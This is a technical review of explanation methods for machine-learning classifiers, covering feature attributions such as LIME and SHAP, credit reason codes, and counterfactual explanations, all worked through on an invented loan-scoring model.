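# Counterfactual and Conversational Explanations of Machine-Learning Classifiers

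## Classifiers, feature attributions and a worked loan example

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, as when a bank's software sorts loan applications into "approve" and "deny". Machine-learning classifiers learn their rules from past cases. Some are simple enough to read, but organisations often prefer neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees, which nobody can understand by inspection. The field of explainable AI tries to make such models understandable, and much of it concerns explaining a single output after the classifier has produced it.

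A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. In a conversational explanation, a person asks successive questions about the classifier and a system answers them. Feature attributions are the most familiar of these three kinds of explanation, and the other two are easiest to understand by comparison with them.

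### Score, threshold and decision boundary

Many classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the US bank Wells Fargo, describes how this usually works in lending. A lender fits a model of the probability that a customer will default, chooses a threshold, and declines applicants whose predicted probability is above it. In practice, a person may make the final decision after seeing the model's result. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another.

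A small invented lender makes this concrete. Its classifier uses three features, with income and debt in thousands, and a higher score is better:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.2 × years in job − 2.0

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. Their score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.1, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and 4 years in the job, scores 0.3, and would get the loan. Someone with the average income and debt but only 2.5 years in the job would score 0 and sit on the decision boundary.

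A model this small needs no separate explanation method. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, call such models directly interpretable and contrast them with opaque models that require a "post-hoc" technique, a second procedure that generates the explanation afterwards. A small model also lets a reader check the results of post-hoc techniques by hand.

### How LIME and SHAP produce a list

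*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found that those on understanding and usability often studied the techniques LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME has to be able to run the classifier but doesn't need access to its internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks exponentially with the squared distance from the original, then fits a linear model to the weighted scores using a limited number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts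 flu, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

LIME relies on the fact that a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. This approximation fails where the classifier bends sharply even near the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) derived that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the partial derivatives, or local slopes. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, for linear functions, the default version for tabular data also ignores features the model does not use. For models that divide the input space into blocks, as decision trees do, they found artifacts that can mislead. On the loan classifier, LIME therefore tracks the slopes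 0.05, −0.10 and 0.2, which are the same for every applicant, approved or refused.

SHAP starts from a comparison. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Begin knowing nothing about the applicant, so that the best guess at the score is the average, 0.3. Learn that the income is 30, and the expected score falls to −0.2. Learn that the debt is 8, and it falls to −0.5. Learn that the applicant has 1 year in the job, and it reaches −1.1. Each feature gets credit for the step that it caused. In many models the size of a step depends on what one already knows, so SHAP averages each feature's step over every possible order:

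$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

Here M is the number of features, R runs over the orders, S^R is the set of features that come before feature i in order R, and v is the expected score given the features in the set. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies all three of these conditions: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

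Three features can be ordered in six ways, but for a linear model with independent features, all six orders give the same steps, so the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average).

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Income | 0.05 | 30 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Debt | −0.10 | 8 | 5 | −0.3 |

The attributions sum to −1.4, which is the gap between the applicant's −1.1 and the average 0.3. (Lundberg and Lee print the starting value for the linear case as the model's constant, which would be −2.0 here. The sum only works if the starting value is the average score.)

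Independence matters because "not knowing" a feature can mean two things, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares. The observational version uses known features to inform the guess about unknown ones. For example, a long time in the job might suggest a higher income. The interventional version ignores that link. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and the observational version still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model did use. In a second test, on peer-to-peer loans, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the interventional version. This is a good reason for someone asking about a particular bank's model to prefer the interventional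 version. That version also keeps the simple linear formula even when features correlate.

### Three audiences, and what the applicant receives

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, including auditors and the people whose data trained it. Most work on explaining single outputs is aimed at three audiences.

An attribution list can be enough for the developer, who wants to improve the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The list for one post showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which the accuracy figure would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

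Someone who uses a classifier's advice to make a decision, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to judge whether to follow it in each case. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has just changed employers after ten years in the same trade may reasonably discount the −0.6 for years in the job.

The applicant wants to understand the decision to contest it or get a different one next time. Tomsett and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict with the lender's, since a lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

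In the United States this last audience typically receives reason codes, a short ranked list of the features that counted most against an applicant, without numbers. A creditor that refuses credit must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9* from the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the creditor scored, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also lets the creditor leave out how a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its circulars applying the duty to complex algorithms, but according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the duty itself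 still stands. A two-reason notice to the applicant in the example could read "length of employment; income", which omits the amounts and possibly the direction in which each factor counted.

The order of the reasons depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, or with those at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose a typical applicant who just passes at the invented lender has an income of 42, a debt of 6 and 2.5 years in the job, which scores exactly 0. With that applicant as the reference, the attributions become −0.6 for income, −0.3 for years in the job and −0.2 for debt. Income now leads only because the reference changed. Both lists add up exactly, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum shows only that the list accounts for the chosen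 comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the decision boundary, because the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues allow any reference, but add that LIME's local line is unsuitable for this job when the refused applicant and the reference are far apart and the line fits badly between them.

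Feature attributions can also mislead when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which late payments add 3 to the log-odds of default and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 together, but nothing separately. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, giving each feature 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by the full 4.

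### The questions people ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treated an explanation as an answer to a question and asked which questions users have. They drew up a question bank from existing explanation methods and tested it in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The bank has six categories of questions about how a model behaves, as well as questions about its training data, its performance and the use of its output. The last column below shows what the refused applicant could learn from the attribution list.

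| Category | In the loan case | Answer from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did I get this result? | Yes, relative to the average applicant |
| Why not | Why did I not get approval? | In part, if the reference is an approved applicant |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | No |
| What if | What if I had a different income or debt? | Only for a change to the average value |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | No |
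| How | How does the classifier treat applicants in general? | No |

Liao and colleagues are stricter and say that local feature importance answers only the "why" question. This slightly understates what SHAP can do, since its values already contain a comparison. The values also answer a few what-if questions. With 4 years in the job instead of 1, the applicant would gain 0.6 and reach −0.5, which is still a refusal. But this works only because the loan score is a plain sum, and even calculating the effect of a rise in income from 30 to 35 requires the income weight, which the list of SHAP values does not give. The list also doesn't give the distance to approval, because its values add up to the applicant's gap of 1.4 to the average applicant, while the applicant needs 1.1 to be approved.

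It is less certain how much people want the other answers. The practitioners ranked "why" questions near the top and recalled only three user questions of the what-if and how-to-be kind. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, so users may not have known to ask. One practitioner who had used LIME on clothing sales found its explanations incomplete. LIME might attribute a poor sales forecast to an item's boot cut, but the user still could not tell whether a skinny cut would have changed the forecast.

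These designers all worked at one company and were speaking for their users. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) collected 54 questions directly from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting unplanned hospital admissions. One participant first asked why a patient was at risk, then what adjustment to the patient's care might help, which is a how-to-be-that question. Later studies found gaps in the bank. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports needs that came up repeatedly among people using an AI system but were missing from the bank. In *Information That Matters* (2024), which covers employment prediction and health monitoring, participants who perceived high risks wanted to know the intentions behind a system's deployment, which no description of the classifier's behaviour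 can explain.

Designers have had to combine methods to answer the questions that do concern behaviour. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) set up a loan-approval task around the six categories and used SHAP only for "why" questions. They used four other methods for the rest, including one that finds the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction. They also built a dialogue interface that matches each question to a method.

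## Counterfactual explanations: definition and computation

A refused applicant who asks "What would get me approved?" is asking about an input on the other side of the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation supplies one. If h is the classifier and x is the applicant's data, a counterfactual is an input x′ with

$$h(x') \neq h(x)$$

The data of a millionaire without debts would satisfy this condition, so definitions also require x′ to be close to x. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) requires a minimal change, with sparsity (changing few features) as a further aim. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) also restrict x′ to inputs that are plausible given the training data.

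A person receives a counterfactual explanation as a conditional sentence. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Variables the sentence doesn't mention stay constant. The applicant at the invented lender could learn that an income of 52 instead of 30, with the same debt and time in the job, would have led to approval. Many such sentences are true of one applicant, and most work on computing counterfactuals is about choosing which ones to present.

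### Adversarial examples, causes in the world and "even if"

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. The same computation can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues point to DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that switches an image's class, and call its result "a counterfactual by a different name". They see two differences in practice. Attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas an explanation should change few enough for a person to take in. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the set of real images, while a counterfactual should describe a case that could exist. The condition h(x′) ≠ h(x) captures neither difference, so the choice of distance and a plausibility requirement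 must account for them. For images, Wachter and colleagues thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could serve reliably as explanations.

A counterfactual explanation is a causal claim about the computer system. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) stresses that changing an input and observing the output reveals what caused the system's decision, but not necessarily what causes anything in the world that the data came from. Wachter and colleagues compare this with explaining a belief. If someone believes a person is honest because that person is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the belief even if it has no bearing on honesty. Similarly, the lender's score rises with years in the job, whether or not staying in a job makes people more likely to repay.

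Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have received the loan from the actions that would have produced that profile. A counterfactual explanation describes only the profile. Advice on actions needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, because one action can affect several features. Staying longer in a job, for example, may also raise the applicant's income.

An "even if" explanation, also called a semifactual, describes a change that leaves the output unchanged. Even if the applicant paid off the whole debt of 8, the score would be −0.3 and the lender would still refuse. This answers "How to still be this" from the question bank. A semifactual uses an input on the same side of the boundary as the original, and is most informative when the two are far apart.

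### The first version: words whose removal changes the class

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, started from a problem in online advertising. Firms don't want their advertisements next to objectionable web pages, so a classifier decides which pages to avoid. Its features are words, often tens of thousands of them or more, and a list with a number for each would be unreadable. Martens and Provost instead defined an explanation as a set E of words from the document D. Removing all of E changes the class, and removing only some of E does not:

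$$C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D), \qquad C(D \setminus E') = C(D)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

In their example, the classifier no longer labels a page as adult content if the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" are removed. Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which may explain why "welcome" is on the list.

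The time needed to try every combination of words grows exponentially with the length of the document, so Martens and Provost used a heuristic search. It removes each word alone and records how much the score changes. If no single word changes the class, the search takes the most promising set of removed words so far, tries adding each remaining word to it, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. The search may miss the shortest explanation, and it works only for pages that the classifier has flagged. For a page that was not flagged, the explanation is usually just that the page contained none of the countless possible combinations of suspicious words.

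Wachter and colleagues thought that this method would not extend easily beyond documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, call that a mistake. In their version, "removing" a feature means setting it to a chosen reference value, such as the average. In the loan example, setting income and years in the job to their averages adds 0.5 and 0.6 to the score, which raises it from −1.1 to 0. No single feature or other pair is enough, and changing all three is unnecessary. The explanation is that the lender refused because income and time in the job were both below average. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that such an answer may suit a manager better than an applicant looking for advice. For the applicant, they suggest reference values from similar people whose applications succeeded.

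### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues let features take any value and looked for the closest input that gives the desired output. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance from the original input x. The number λ sets the weight given to missing the target relative to moving away from x. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

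For the distance they suggested

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature varies by taking the median of all cases' distances from the feature's median. Dividing the change in each feature by that feature's MAD puts income and years on a common scale and makes a change of a given size count less in features that vary a lot between people. A few extreme cases affect the MAD less than they affect the standard deviation.

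Suppose the deviations at the invented lender are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. The applicant needs 1.1 more points.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 more years in the job | 0 | 5.5/3 = 1.83 |
| Income up by 22 | 0 | 22/10 = 2.2 |
| Debt cleared, income up by 6 | 0 | 8/4 + 6/10 = 2.6 |
| Debt cleared | −0.3 | Not a counterfactual |

The nearest counterfactual is 5.5 more years in the job. This describes the classifier correctly but is little use to someone who needs a loan sooner. The ranking also depends on the other people in the lender's data. If their incomes varied more, with a deviation of 15, the rise in income would have a distance of 1.47 and would rank first.

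This applicant's case shows why λ has to grow. With λ = 1, the objective is lowest at 1.3 more years, which leaves the score at −0.83. With λ = 10, it is lowest at 5.1 more years, with a score of −0.08, and with λ = 100, at 5.46 more years, with a score of −0.01. The search approaches the boundary from the refused side but never reaches it, so whoever runs it should aim slightly past the threshold or check the class at the end.

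The choice of distance is also why only one feature changes. Each unit of distance adds 0.6 points if the change is in years, 0.5 if it is in income and 0.4 if it is in debt, so the smallest sufficient change is in years alone. Squaring the scaled differences would make one large change count for more than several small ones. The solution would then combine 2.6 more years, an income higher by 7.1 and a debt lower by 2.3.

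Wachter and colleagues compared distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Using plain squared differences, the search first set race to fractions and negative numbers, although the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for black. They then ran it once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. These are the answers for one white student:

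| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The GPA of 8.4 is far outside the normal range. It appears because GPA has a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, a large jump in GPA counts as a small change.

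For both black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's output depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, even though the same network scored those students. So a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

### Making the answer usable

A counterfactual chosen only for its closeness to the original input may call for changes that nobody could make, or describe a person unlike anyone who exists. Researchers have therefore added further requirements, but a survey of more than 50 technical papers by Karimi and colleagues found that many of these were supported by only a few of the available methods.

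The simplest addition is to rule out certain changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a man who learns that the system would not have warned him of a heart attack if he were a woman. They put an infinite penalty on changing such a feature, which directs the search towards several modest changes in daily habits. A person can also set a permitted range for each feature. If the applicant's years in the job stay at 1 and income can rise by at most 10, the nearest counterfactual becomes an income of 40 with a debt of 2. It is farther away than the unrestricted counterfactual, at a distance of 2.5 rather than 1.83, but the applicant might be able to achieve it.

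Several changes to the search can make counterfactuals more plausible. In a test on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within its range in the training data. This still allows odd combinations, such as a very high income in a person's first year of work. Other methods require x′ to lie where training cases are dense, or pull it towards a prototype, a typical member of the desired class. Each of these methods usually produces a counterfactual further from the applicant. Limits on separate features also ignore causal links between them, such as the fact that people get older while earning a degree.

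Sparsity is harder to build in because the number of changed features varies in whole steps, which gives a gradient-based search no useful gradient. Penalizing the sum of absolute differences encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) increase sparsity after the search by undoing small changes to numerical features, one at a time, for as long as the predicted class stays the same.

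#### Several different answers: DiCE

Wachter and colleagues already suggested giving people several counterfactuals, and proposed collecting them by starting the search from different random points. Nothing in that procedure prevents the results from being nearly identical. The method of Mothilal and colleagues, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals at once and rewards differences between them:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

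$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}$$

The yloss term pushes each counterfactual c_i into the desired class, the distance term keeps it near x, and the determinant of K grows as the counterfactuals move further apart. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as the distance between them grows. DiCE averages distances over the features, so in the loan example the pair "5.5 more years" and "income up by 22" has a determinant of about 0.82. The pair "income up by 22" and "income up by 23" has a determinant of about 0.06, so the search will avoid it unless closeness is weighted far more heavily than variety.

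DiCE also uses a hinge loss instead of a squared loss. The hinge loss falls to zero once the predicted probability of approval is safely past the threshold, at about 0.73. A squared loss with a target of 1 would push the probability towards certainty, which takes a larger change than the applicant needs. For categorical features such as occupation, DiCE counts any change as a distance of 1, because the frequencies of categories in the data indicate little about how hard a change would be.

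Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering income, two kinds of credit and bail. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when it was asked for ten. Without the diversity term, searches increasingly returned duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. However, the added variety put DiCE's counterfactuals further from the original inputs. Some were also hard to use. One included getting married among the changes that led to a higher predicted income, probably because married people in the data earned more. Others changed a bail applicant's race, which is useless as advice but could alert an auditor to bias.

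DiCE is still in regular use. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as one of its standard baselines, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* builds on it.

### Exact search by integer programming

Wachter et al. and Mothilal et al. use gradient-based searches, which repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most improves the objective. These searches can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. They also fail on decision trees, because a tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same score, so a small step usually leaves the score unchanged.

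Suppose the lender used a tree that approves anyone with an income of at least 45, and anyone else only if their debt is at most 3 and they have at least 2 years in the job. The gradient at the applicant's position would be zero, but one can still calculate the distance to each approving leaf. Raising income to 45 has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5. Cutting debt to 3 and staying one more year in the job has a distance of 5/4 + 1/3 ≈ 1.58. These are the only two routes to approval, so the income route is the nearest.

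Integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search for counterfactuals in tree models with too many leaves to check by hand. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives each leaf a variable that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one leaf must have a 1, the counterfactual must meet that leaf's conditions, and the leaf must predict the desired class. For an ensemble, the method selects one leaf in every tree and requires the average of the trees' outputs to pass the threshold. Many neural networks can be encoded in the same way, because each of their units either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero, and a variable of 0 or 1 can record which. A solver can then find the nearest counterfactual and prove that there is no nearer one.

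The proof requires access to the model's internals, as the integer-programming methods in Karimi and colleagues' survey generally do. Many heuristic methods only submit inputs and read the outputs, so an outside auditor could use them without the lender's cooperation, which an exact search would need.

### From a point to a range

The nearest counterfactual usually lies on the decision boundary or just past it, which makes it fragile. An applicant who aims for an income of 52 and reaches 51.5 will fail. So will one who reaches 52 while their debt creeps up to 8.5. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature within which the classifier gives the other class. Maragno and colleagues construct it by looking for the nearest x′ that stays in the class wanted under every small shift s:

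$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x' + s) \geq \tau \ \text{ for every } s \text{ with } |s_k| \leq \rho \text{ for all } k$$

Here τ is the threshold and ρ is the permitted shift in each feature after scaling. The shifts form a box around x′, so the person can choose any value in each range independently of the others.

The box contains infinitely many points, so a solver cannot check them one by one. Maragno and colleagues instead alternate between two smaller problems. They find the nearest input that stays valid under every shift on a short list, then look for the shift that does the most to make that input invalid and add it to the list.

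In the loan example, years in the job stay fixed at 1, while income can shift by up to 5 and debt by up to 2. The list of shifts starts with only the zero shift, so the first answer is the ordinary counterfactual, an income of 52 with a debt of 8. The most damaging shift lowers the income to 47 and raises the debt to 10, for a score of −0.45. Once this shift is on the list, the nearest input has an income of 61 with a debt of 8, and no permitted shift from there leads to a refusal. The applicant can have any income from 56 to 66 together with any debt from 6 to 10. The lowest income in this range is 4 higher than the ordinary counterfactual's 52 because it also has to be enough when the debt grows to 10.

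A linear score like this one does not need the alternation, because a formula gives the most damaging shift directly. Trees do need it, but the procedure is certain to finish only if the score changes gradually, and a tree's score jumps at the edges of its leaves. Maragno and colleagues give an example in which the procedure runs forever, each time finding a damaging shift only slightly past the boundary. They therefore replace the tree's score with a continuous one that falls as an input moves deeper into a refusal leaf. The classes stay the same, except possibly exactly on the edges, and the most damaging shift is now one that moves the input deep into such a leaf.

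Maragno and colleagues tested the procedure on 20 inputs from each of three datasets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. On diabetes data with eight features and a permitted shift of 5% of each feature's range, the search took about a second for a shallow decision tree. Large ensembles of trees, which are among the models that most need explaining, often exceeded the limit. With a random forest of 100 trees, 13 of the 20 searches ran out of time, and with 100 boosted trees all 20 did. A search that runs out of time can still return a counterfactual with a smaller box. They attribute the time mainly to the complexity of the model and not to the number of features. Their results for neural networks fit this explanation less well, because a network with one layer of 100 units took about 6 seconds on the diabetes data, but half of its searches ran out of time on a dataset with 34 features.

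The guarantee assumes that the lender keeps the same classifier, and Maragno and colleagues show that a box of any size can fail after a small change to the model. The method also changes only numerical features and holds categorical ones fixed. Maragno and colleagues left the question of how users interpret the ranges to later work.

### Computed quality and people's ratings

Researchers usually compare methods by metrics such as the number of changed features or the distance from the original input. Mothilal and colleagues also used a simple algorithm as a stand-in for a person. They gave it the original input and a few counterfactuals, and it assigned each new input the class of the nearest of these examples. With at most ten counterfactuals, it matched the classifier's behaviour around the original input about as well as LIME did with 5,000 samples. They emphasised that people would have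 to be the final judges.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate counterfactuals. They trained classifiers to recognise poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and generated counterfactuals with a method that favours prototypes. They chose 85 of these (30 each for mushrooms and obesity, and 25 for heart disease) to cover a wide range of metric values. Each of 167 online participants saw 12 counterfactuals in tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated their perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction on a four-point scale. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Because the five ratings mostly rose and fell together, Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality score.

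They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

- the number of changed features
- the distance from the original input
- the distance from the training data
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- whether a second classifier agrees with the new class
- a "trust score", which is higher when the counterfactual is closer to training cases of its own class than to those of any other
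- how much of the SHAP importance the changed features account for

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined quality score (0.31). The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

The results differed by dataset. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number of changes and the distance, correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, detail and overall quality. Liedeker and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, they took correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 to suggest that people preferred more comprehensive explanations. They found no significant correlations for heart disease.

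The direction of these preferences is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If it was not reversed, a positive correlation would mean that people liked the explanation less. Either way, the pooled correlations are weak and the results are inconsistent across datasets.

Combining metrics helped little. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Every average R² they report for a kind of model was below 0. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the example they examine most closely, used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33.

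With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed moderate ones. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could predict their ratings. The accuracy question asked whether the classifier's prediction was right, so it barely assessed the counterfactual itself. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a counterfactual with a better score on one of these metrics is a better explanation for people. None of the seven metrics captures whether a person could carry out the change, as Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the advice to spend 5.5 more years in the job would score very well on the number of changed features and on distance.

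## What a counterfactual says that an attribution list does not

However people rate it, a counterfactual can contain information that an attribution list lacks. Two very small classifiers are enough to prove this.

### Two classifiers with the same list

Suppose two lenders look only at whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether their credit history is short. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an output of 1 means refusal. The AND lender refuses people who have both problems. The OR lender refuses people who have at least one. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both problems.

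The Shapley computation starts from a baseline person with neither problem and adds the applicant's problems one at a time. The AND lender's output changes when the second problem is added, and the OR lender's changes when the first is added.

| Order | AND: missed payment | AND: short history | OR: missed payment | OR: short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
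| Short history first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two lenders give the same list but different counterfactuals. The AND lender would approve the applicant if either problem went away, while the OR lender would approve them only if both did. An applicant who sees only the list cannot tell which lender they are dealing with. If it is the OR lender and they fix only one problem, they will be refused again.

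Whether the two lenders' attributions match depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average over all four possible applicants, each feature gets 3/8 at the AND lender and 1/8 at the OR lender. A different baseline can therefore distinguish these two lenders, at least for a reader who knows how to interpret the numbers.

A single counterfactual does not determine the attribution list either. "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" is true both at the AND lender and at a third lender that looks only at missed payments, where the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

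Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that a counterfactual explains a decision, while feature importance explains a score. In their example, a job applicant would have got an interview if their CV had included the programming language Python. SHAP ranks Python below several other features, but changing those features would not necessarily have led to an interview.

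### A theorem about richer models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity is widespread. They imagine a user who has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to δ in either direction. The user has two possible responses in mind, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls", and may use any rule to choose between them from the attributions. The rule's specificity and sensitivity are its success rates in the two cases, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

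$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, so no rule can guarantee anything better. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
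- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to behave in either way inside that range and to follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the conditions on the method. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough to meet the last condition.

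A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the model gives an approval probability of 0.2 to an applicant with an income of 30, and 0.5 to the baseline applicant, whose income is 40. Completeness then fixes the attribution at −0.3. The probability might rise steadily between the two incomes in one such model, and fall to 0.1 at an income of 33 before rising to 0.5 in another. Earning 3 more helps the applicant under the first model and hurts under the second, but the attribution is −0.3 in both. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

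The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope cannot change. In the lender's three-feature score, income has an attribution of −0.5 and is 10 below the average, so anyone who knows the average can work out that its weight is 0.05. The theorem also does not cover the gradient, which gives the right answer for small enough changes. Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case, so the networks people actually train might behave better.

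To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

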